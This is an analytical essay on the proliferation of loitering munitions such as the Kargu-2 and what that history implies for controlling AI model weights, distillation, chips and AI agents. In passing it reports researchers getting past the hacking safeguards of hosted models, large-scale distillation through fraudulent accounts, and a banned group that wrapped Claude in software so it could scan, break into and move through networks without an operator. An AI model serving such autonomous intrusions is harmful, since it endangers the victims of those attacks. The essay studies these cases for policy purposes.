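In its 2018 video, STM said the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates, which suggests a more modest capability. The basic Shahed can do the same without recognising targets. Even in 2018, then, STM's advertising left it unclear whether a person or the software would choose what to hit.

### The UN panel's paragraph on Libya

On 27 March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli announced an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, with Turkish support. In its March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring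 data connectivity" to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The "or" makes it unclear which weapons attacked the convoys. In the sentence about programming, the panel described how the drones had been set up, but did not say that any particular strike took place without an operator. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but it referred to the Pantsir air-defence systems that were supposed to protect them. The panel did not report that an autonomous drone had killed anyone.

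The passage, part of a 548-page report, went almost unnoticed for two months, until Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the incident, if confirmed, would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning.

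The claim about the Kargu-2 could have had one source or several, and the people most likely to know are anonymous. It is often said to depend on a single confidential source, and Aviation Week's *Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* (2021) reported that a footnote attributed it to one. The paragraph containing the claim does end with the footnote "Confidential source", but that footnote follows a sentence about a Turkish jamming system and may cover only that sentence. A separate footnote to the whole subsection lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses and social media.

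The panel was also badly placed to find out whether the drones had acted autonomously. It travelled to Libya only in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began, and Turkey gave it little or no information about the weapons Turkey had supplied. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary published by Theatrum Belli, doubts that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. Such an intercept would show whether an operator was in contact with a drone, which witnesses and pictures of wreckage can hardly do.

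### Turkey's denials

STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the claim in June 2021. Bode and Watts quote him as saying that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". He also said that its AI was for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, which confirms that the drone has software for recognising people.

Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said that Turkey's ally had used Kargu-2s in Libya multiple times. They said the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that Turkey could field an autonomous attack capability but that its forces attacked only targets they had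 identified with certainty.

Demir also said that humans controlled navigation to the target, whereas STM and the military sources described autonomous flight. The discrepancy is probably due more to loose wording than to deceit, but it shows that these statements are poor evidence of the weapon's settings.

At about the same time, STM dropped "autonomous" from its description of the weapon and began to stress that an operator carries out every strike. Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed only its language, not the drone, because the change came so soon after the publicity. This seems right. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and a reason to play it down when the UN is interested, so neither version of the brochure is reliable evidence of what the weapon can do.

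### What analysts concluded

Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated the panel's paragraph as showing that autonomous weapons had been used. Most specialists were more careful. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had been. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so casualties would be hard to attribute to any one weapon.

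*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found it "impossible to say" whether the strike crossed the threshold for autonomous weapons. A drone whose software searches an area and chooses among different kinds of target would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If the software only locks on to a target and follows it through the camera, the drone is more like a heat-seeking missile. Most of the panel's wording is consistent with the second possibility, since a drone that has locked on needs no data link either. Only the word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets themselves.

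| Claim about the Kargu-2 | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| STM advertised an autonomous mode | Its 2018 video and later marketing | Certain |
| It has software that recognises people and vehicles | STM's marketing, repeated in its denial | Likely |
| It can attack without an operator's approval | STM's older marketing, Demir's remark | Plausible, but STM denies it |
| Turkey's allies used it in Libya | UN panel, Turkish military sources | Well established |
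| It attacked in Libya without an operator | One sentence by the UN panel | Unproven |

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the debate about a first killing missed the important questions. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that a commander could lawfully use such a drone without live supervision in an area with no civilians. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender pose a harder problem, because the law forbids attacking them and image recognition may fail to identify them. The panel described strikes on retreating troops.

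The panel's finding that Turkey broke the embargo by sending the drones does not depend on whether an operator approved each strike.

### Who has bought it

The publicity does not seem to have hurt sales. STM announced a Kargu export in July 2021, while it was still denying the panel's account. In *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025), the company said that more than ten countries were using the weapon, but did not name them.

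| Date | Recipient | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Libya's Tripoli government | UN panel, Turkish military sources | Presence confirmed, terms of supply unknown |
| June 2024 | Azerbaijan | Soldier with a Kargu at an exercise there | Sale unconfirmed |
| May 2025 | Unnamed, armour-piercing version | STM | Seller's statement only |
| June 2025 | Unnamed, armour-piercing version | STM | Seller's statement only |
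| January 2026 | Unnamed member of NATO and the EU | STM | Seller's statement only |

The Azerbaijani entry comes from a picture in Yaylali's Janes article *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*. The picture is a still from a video that Azerbaijan's defence ministry released. The caption does not give the nationality of the soldier pictured, and Turkish troops could have brought the drone with them.

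In *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), STM counted 15 user countries on four continents, but that total covers all its drones, so some of the 15 may have no Kargus. Its other drones include the Alpagu, a smaller fixed-wing loitering munition, and the Boyga, a quadcopter that drops mortar rounds. Janes reported that the Boyga's first foreign customer was an African country.

The European contract includes software. STM is to mount the Kargu and the Alpagu on the customer's armoured vehicles and connect them to battle-management software, which helps crews follow a fight and coordinate their weapons. The two sides will do the integration work together, but STM announced no local manufacture under the contract.

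The announcement says the Kargu has AI and swarming capabilities, and also that the operator has complete control over "target detection and engagement". Both claims can be true if the software proposes targets and a person approves them. But STM has not published which functions foreign customers receive, and an exporter could sell the same airframe with some of them disabled. Even a confirmed Kargu purchase therefore does not show that the buyer has autonomous targeting.

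### Human control in 24 loitering munitions

Bode and Watts looked for the same gap between advertising and capability across the industry. They studied 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten countries, and at least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. For each weapon, they recorded what it could reportedly do by itself in flight and in targeting, and the operator's role. They used material from manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, and otherwise specialist media, other catalogues and social media.

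All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied appeared to have some autonomous or automated navigation. Most manufacturers advertised a "human in the loop", an operator who must authorise each strike, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack. But at least eight also had some form of target-recognition software, according to their makers or others who described them. They concluded that the munitions appeared to have a "latent capability" to find and attack a target without further human input.

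If this is right, a software setting may be enough to remove the need for the operator's approval. But the evidence for this is stronger for some weapons than for others. Software that recognises a tank may not have permission to fire at it, and the manufacturer may have built the operator's approval into the system too deeply for a setting to remove. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not verify the claims about target recognition, and that open sources cannot show how armies use these functions.

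Manufacturers also advertise ordinary functions as "autonomous". Elbit, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker, calls it "fully autonomous" but says it strikes "operator-designated targets". The Polish Warmate's "fully autonomous attack mode" also works on targets that someone has already selected. Michael Horowitz, who later promoted LUCAS at the Pentagon, told Wired in 2022 that the autonomy companies boast about often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a human has identified.

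Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3, and only the Kargu-2 was among the eight weapons with recognition software. The other seven reportedly recognised targets without their makers mentioning AI. They may use older methods, or their makers may have chosen different words. Counting references to AI is therefore a poor way to measure how far automatic targeting has spread, and could overstate or understate it.

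Jamming gives manufacturers a reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone whose operator must approve each strike needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, said in 2020 that greater autonomy would make its munitions less vulnerable to jamming. An army that keeps losing drones to jamming is under pressure to let the software finish the attack, even if the drones were marketed as being under human control.

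### Software that arrives without the airframe

In the war in Ukraine, the two sides have obtained targeting software and the computers to run it separately from the drones.

Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, could search for and select targets by itself, and that it used a computer module from the American company Nvidia on a Chinese-made board. The agency also found an Nvidia module in an upgraded Iranian-made Shahed-136. Nvidia sells these modules around the world for robots and smart cameras, so a buyer does not need a weapons supplier to get one.

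The wreckage is good evidence that the computers were aboard but weaker evidence of what they did, because the same module can steer a drone by comparing the ground with stored images, follow a target that an operator has chosen, or choose one itself. Ukrainian intelligence may have recovered enough of the V2U's software to determine which of these it did. For now, the claim that the V2U targets autonomously is credible and better evidence than a manufacturer's advertisement, but it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

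Drones supplied to Ukraine show the separation of software from airframe more clearly. Auterion, a software company with offices in the United States and Germany, announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukrainian manufacturers would supply the drones. The German company Helsing's first 4,000 strike drones, the HF-1, combined German software with an airframe developed with a Ukrainian partner.

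A customer in this position doesn't need to import a finished loitering munition or write the software itself. Ukraine could use the kits quickly because it had cheap airframes and experienced pilots. An army without those would have to acquire them first. The arrangement also makes updates valuable, because a supplier can change a program in response to new jamming much faster than a factory can change an airframe.

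STM has improved the Kargu in a similar way, and credits a project called KERKES with letting it operate in swarms and without satellite navigation (STM, 2025). In a swarm, several drones share information and coordinate an attack. Al-Monitor reports a limit of 20 drones. The Kargu entered Turkish service in 2018, so its owners could in principle receive such functions for drones they already had, if the onboard computer could run them.

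The American LUCAS drone could develop in the same way. US Central Command described the drones in December 2025 as designed to operate autonomously, which may mean only that they fly themselves to a set location. But the government owns the design, so it could buy swarming software from a company that has never built a drone.

The AI in these weapons has spread more unevenly than the airframes, and by a different route. Before 2023 it was mainly a feature that a few manufacturers advertised. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have obtained commercial computers and software for drones they make themselves. Many Kargu customers may own a weapon with recognition software, but there is no confirmed case of any of them using it to attack without an operator.

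### Does export law miss the software?

Critics of arms-export law sometimes argue that it was written for hardware, and that because it classifies weapons by range and payload, it does not cover the software that selects their targets.

This is a fair criticism of the MTCR. Its lists include software, but mainly for missiles and drones that reach its range thresholds, and the Kargu's range is far below them. The Arms Trade Treaty covers most major conventional weapons but does not mention software.

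The criticism is wrong about the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which Turkey belongs, because the arrangement's munitions list covers software. Entry 21 includes software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain any listed weapon, and all loitering munitions are listed. It also includes software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of a listed weapon, which would include a program written to turn a commercial drone into a loitering munition. The EU uses almost the same list, and its common rules on arms exports apply to software whether it is sent electronically or on a disk.

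A Turkish or German company needs a licence to export a targeting program, just as it does for the drone. The control list treats a program that attacks without an operator's approval the same as one that waits for it. Officials can ask about this difference when they review an application, but neither Wassenaar nor the EU has set a stricter standard for autonomous targeting.

Sending a software update for a weapon that is already abroad is, in principle, another export. Whether it needs a new licence depends on what the original licence allowed and what the update does. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) distinguish maintenance from improvement. Software directly related to a weapon normally needs authorisation before it leaves the country, but basic operating and maintenance information is exempt if the recipient already has the weapon lawfully. A separate exemption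 lets foreign owners send weapons back for servicing, but it excludes any upgrade that changes their "basic performance or capability". By that test, correcting a fault would usually count as maintenance, but adding an autonomous attack mode would not.

Israel and the United States disagreed about the same distinction in the Harpy dispute, when Israel called its work on China's drones maintenance and American officials called it an upgrade. China had to ship components to Israel for the work, so American officials could learn of it and demand that Israel keep the components. If the improvement had been only a software file, Israel could have sent it to China without a physical shipment.

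UN embargoes probably cover software updates too. The resolution on Libya bans assistance related to military activities as well as weapons. The UN panel counted Turkish lessons in diving and abseiling for the Tripoli government's forces as violations, so it could hardly have exempted new software for their Kargus. But the panel found out about the lessons because people could see them, and a software update could go unseen.

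The larger weakness is that autonomous use is hard to detect. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. UNIDIR adds that even taking a weapon apart will not always show what it can do. An inspector visiting a foreign customer can count drones but cannot easily tell whether anyone has changed their settings since delivery. Bode and Watts want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions and to publish more about how operators control them. Export officials could attach similar conditions to a licence, but they would depend heavily on what the seller and customer chose to tell them.

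Licensing also has little effect on software that is already public. Wassenaar exempts programs in the public domain, and ordinary object-recognition programs have many civilian uses. Engineers in Russia could download one, adapt it into targeting software that recognises military vehicles, and install it in a drone built there without anyone exporting a weapon or military program to them.

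## What carries over to model weights

Like public recognition software, the weights of an open-weight AI model are largely beyond the reach of export licensing. People who doubt that governments can control advanced AI in the way they control weapons usually reason in four steps:

1. Making a weapon took designs, know-how, parts and a production line.
2. Controls worked where few suppliers held one of these and were willing to refuse a buyer.
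3. With AI, the design and the product are the same file of weights, and copies cost almost nothing.
4. So control has to come before a developer releases the weights or someone steals them, or it has to act on the computing power that runs them.

### What refusal achieved with weapons

The Shahed fits the first step well. Russia bought the design and the training from Iran, but still had to build a factory and import engines. The maker of LUCAS had no Iranian help, which shows that designs and know-how are a low barrier to making a simple drone in a country with an aerospace industry. Even so, each LUCAS needed its own engine, airframe and hours of labour. Copying, stealing or buying the design did not remove the cost of producing each drone.

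The claim about few willing suppliers is harder to defend, because even a successful refusal, such as Israel's over the Harpy upgrade, at most delayed the buyer. China could probably hurt Russian drone production more than any other supplier, but it has kept selling.

Defenders of export controls can reply that they only expected delay. That seems fair, and delay may matter more for AI than it did for weapons. A Harpy delivered in 1999 was still useful a decade later, while a year-old AI model is well behind the best ones.

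### A file that needs no factory

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). At one byte per parameter, it takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can copy it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and would take about 37 minutes.

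Running the model takes much more equipment. The chips need enough memory to hold all the weights, plus working space for the text the model is processing. Nvidia's B300, a recent AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Four could hold the weights with little room to spare, so a server with eight is a more realistic minimum. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, running one copy on eight chips would cost about $58 an hour.

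Suppose someone wanted 6,000 copies, the number of drones in the Alabuga contract.

| | 6,000 Shahed-type drones | 6,000 running copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the design | Blueprints, source code, 600,000 hours of training | One terabyte, about 13 minutes |
| Making one more | A kit priced at $193,000, plus assembly | Another copy of the file |
| Equipment | A factory with a planned staff of 2,430 | 48,000 rented chips |
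| Cost | $1.75 billion | About $8.3 million a day |
| After one use | Destroyed | Ready for the next task |

Renting servers for thousands of copies would cost as much as the drone contract after about seven months, but few users would need that many. One server can work on many requests at once. If it handled 50, then 6,000 simultaneous tasks would need 120 servers and cost about $6,900 an hour. Copying the weights costs almost nothing in either case, and the chips can do other work afterwards.

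The third step is weakest here because a file of model weights is not a capability by itself. Its holder needs chips, engineers and a use for the model, just as an army needs trained crews. The copy also misses the developer's later improvements, much as China's Harpys did when Israel refused to upgrade them. But anyone with a credit card can rent chips, and the holder can train the model further without the developer's help. Age also matters less if the worry is a single dangerous ability. For example, an old model that can find flaws in software remains dangerous until someone has fixed those flaws.

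Weights can reach new holders by routes that roughly match those of loitering munitions.

| Route | Nearest case among weapons | What the new holder gets | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Licensed production, if the licence went to everyone | The whole model | The developer's decision beforehand |
| Theft or leak | Captured Shaheds | The whole model | The developer's security |
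| Distillation | ASN-301 | Some of the abilities, in another model | Limits on access, shortage of chips |
| Staff changing employers | Iranian training of Russian workers | Methods | Very little |
| Independent discovery | Unrelated drones with triangular wings | A similar ability | Shortage of chips and money |

### Open release and the lag

Iran gave Russia about as much control over a weapon as a seller can, but it dealt with one customer and charged a high price. A developer that publishes weights gives the finished model to everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall a published model, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards with further training.

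How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability higher, at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The British government's AI institute estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

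*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models across 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. If developers hold stronger unreleased models, the best open models are further behind than the estimates suggest.

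Even ten months is much shorter than the intervals for weapons. China took at least twelve years to go from receiving Harpy to showing the ASN-301, and the United States took at least 18 months to copy the much simpler Shahed. The comparison is loose because the AI figures measure how long it takes anyone to reach the same test score by any method.

Developers in several countries keep releasing new models. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

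This makes American restraint look less useful. An August 2026 commentary in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. Similarly, countries that couldn't buy the American Reaper drone bought drones from China or Turkey. The argument is strong for any model no better than those Chinese companies already publish, but much weaker for a model clearly ahead of them, because publishing it would shorten the lag for everyone at once.

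### Theft, leaks and people who change jobs

The LLaMA leak shows how little an end-use promise protects a file. In early 2023 Meta gave the model's weights only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. One person could spread the weights by uploading them, whereas the wrecked Harop in Libya had to get there through a port or airfield.

Theft is also hard to trace. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a thief who runs the model in private leaves no wreckage for investigators to photograph. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly argues that nobody can verify the end use of any model that runs on local hardware.

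The size of the weights file gives defenders a small advantage. If a developer limited all traffic leaving its most sensitive servers to one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days, which leaves time to notice the theft. Such limits hinder staff who need to move the weights, and they don't stop a dishonest employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Still, the weights are kept in a few known places that a developer can guard, unlike the drones an army fires.

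People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Departing staff can lawfully take their know-how about training models with them. This helps a company that already has money and chips, just as Iranian training sped up a Russian industry that could probably have managed without it.

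### Distillation

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model learns to behave like the stronger one, and the developer does not need the stronger one's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

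Training a model on another model's outputs transfers some skills better than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on outputs from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored about 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the commercial models' written reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the reasoning raised its score from 11 percent to only 12 to 16 percent. The small model's own capacity seems to have limited what it could learn.

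A model's written reasoning is to a distiller roughly what Harpy's seeker was to China's engineers, the most valuable part and the hardest to reproduce. Developers can hide it and show users a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries.

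In the most detailed complaint, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Similarly, when shell companies that supply Russian drone factories are sanctioned, new ones replace them.

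Anthropic competes with the accused companies and favours tighter chip controls, and the evidence for its attributions comes mostly from its own records. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), offers some independent support. In one paper from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen model. Such papers show that the practice is common and fairly open, but they don't confirm the fraudulent accounts.

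Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The delay of Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, gives the official's view some support, because a person who spoke to Reuters attributed it partly to American companies becoming better at preventing distillation. But in November 2026 Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models three or four times its size. If that is accurate, better design explains part of the progress.

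The delay suggests that a seller of hosted access can do what Israel did with the Harpy upgrade. The distiller keeps the answers it has already collected but gets few new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new measures cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The measures also cost the company what it called meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for their questions. Anthropic acknowledged that distillers can turn to other developers' models if those developers don't build similar defences, the same weakness that undid many controls on weapons and parts.

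### The same discovery twice

Perfect security at one developer would not stop another from developing the same capabilities independently. On 5 December 2026, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

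Two such discoveries in a short period suggest that the ability came from the general level of the models and not from one company's secret. The discoveries were not fully independent, since the companies recruit from the same pool of people and read the same research, but Chinese companies read that research too. Similar drones also appeared in countries that had no known specimen to copy, once engines and electronics were cheap enough. The case is somewhat encouraging for control because only two companies seem to have had the result and both chose to hold it back, though a third developer might have published it.

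### American law on weights

The United States has tried to control weights directly only once. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), required a licence to export advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Open-weight models were exempt, so a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights.

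Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, although some accounts call the announcement a repeal. A new regulation, in force since 19 November 2026, removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

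On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this the first time the department had treated a model itself, and not its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction two weeks later and dropped the whole requirement on 30 June.

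The letter's legality is doubtful. Users of a hosted model see its answers but never its weights, and officials had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the defence that giving access amounts to handing over the technology, because a determined user could extract it through distillation, but finds this unconvincing. American rules already exclude compiled programs from the controls on showing technology to foreigners within the country, even though engineers can, with effort, reverse-engineer those programs too.

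No American rule currently lists model weights as a controlled item. The government could still send a company another letter, or rely on general bans on certain military and intelligence uses. Sending weights abroad would be much more clearly an export than answering a question, so a letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis. None of these powers would help with a model that someone has already published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls have to act at chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are public.

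Chinese open-weight models have also escaped restriction so far. Some American officials suggested controls on them in retaliation for distillation, and the industry campaigned against the idea. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by October the government had put no Chinese company on its trade blacklist over distillation. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, opposes a ban but calls for developers of open models to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, as closed developers would have to. For an open model, that has to happen before publication.

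### Chips as the remaining bottleneck

Chips are the one part of the process that nobody can download, which is why so much American policy depends on them. They also limit several of the routes, because a company needs chips to run stolen weights or to train a distilled copy of a model.

The United States has loosened some chip controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened control over Chinese companies' renting of American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100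 chips, which date from 2022. The rule also counts linked data centres together and covers later changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, unless the customer's parent company is American.

There is reason to expect chip export controls to leak. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run some 300 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Companies can also use chips abroad without importing them. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. Whether such arrangements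 broke the older rules is disputed.

Conditions for end-use checks are much better for AI chips than for drone parts. Tracing of drone parts showed that Western chips kept reaching Russian factories despite the controls, but most of those parts were too cheap to be worth checking. An AI chip costs thousands of times as much, very few companies make the best ones, and a useful number of them needs a large building with a lot of electricity.

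Early evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Z.AI's already late model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. The rent for a B300 fell 7 percent in the weeks around the new rule, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. However, these accounts come from people close to companies that would like the rule relaxed, and many other things affect rental prices. The evidence also concerns only the training of new models. Chip controls do much less to stop a small group from running an existing model, because a few dozen chips are enough if the group has a copy of the weights.

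### Keeping AI from others, or using the delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect the great powers to deter each other, partly by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Non-proliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips as they track fissile material, and developers would protect their weights from theft.

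Their aim is limited in this way, so China's success in evading controls does not refute them. The weapons record partly supports them, since armed groups without a sponsor got no further than improvised drones. But such a group could download a capable model, so for weights the plan depends on developers everywhere refusing to publish dangerous models. Several leading developers are Chinese companies that publish their models as a matter of strategy.

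Critics most often attack the comparison with nuclear weapons. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that chips, like uranium, are a scarce physical input, with the United States and China controlling more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But it argues that the important similarities end there, because AI has no sharp division between civil and military programmes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were partly enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that the nuclear model distracts from practical rules for each sector.

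Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raises a different objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first developer to reach a new ability spends heavily, but others reach it later for much less. Toner argues that trying to stop them for good would mean controlling ever more people and ever more ordinary computers. She would rather treat the time before others catch up as an "adaptation buffer", when governments and companies prepare for the ability to become common.

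Both camps expect a delay, and chip controls and better security could lengthen it, which would help Toner's plan as well as Hendrycks's. They differ over what happens when the delay ends. Preparation works well for abilities that defenders can also use, such as finding software flaws, as long as they act in time. It works less well against help with building a biological weapon, because defences might take many years to develop and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. For abilities like this, the case for refusing to publish weights seems strong, even if the refusal holds for only a year or two.

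The cryptographic discovery is an early test of the buffer. After it, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to switch earlier, in the first half of 2027, to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. If open-weight models trail by the six or seven months that Epoch AI measured for hacking, they could find the same weaknesses in June or July. The companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, which would allow more time. But most organisations that rely on the old algorithms are slower than Anthropic and OpenAI, and many will probably still be using them when the buffer runs out.

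## What carries over to AI agents

Someone who downloads a model's weights has only one part of an AI agent. The agent also needs software that passes the model's instructions to other programs, returns the results and keeps track of the task. It needs tools, such as a web browser or a network scanner, and data to work on. Somebody has to pay for the computing power each step uses, and a person has to choose the task and judge whether the agent has done it.

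These parts roughly match the layers of a loitering munition, and a new user can likewise get them from different places.

| Part of an agent | Nearest layer of a loitering munition | How easy it is to get |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Targeting software | Free, if a model some months behind the best will do |
| Connecting software | Navigation | Free versions exist, and skilled users improve them |
| Tools and data | Sensor and warhead | Many tools are free, but the most useful data is often private |
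| Computing budget | Airframe and engine | For rent by the hour |
| User skill | Trained crew | Unevenly spread and slow to acquire |

A customer with hosted access gets the model and the computing power from the same developer, and can lose both at the same time.

The connecting software matters more than its low price suggests. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100 and counted how many known attack techniques its user had asked for help with. A group that had broken into government and infrastructure networks in several countries got the highest score, though it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model scan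 a network, break in and choose its next step without waiting for an operator.

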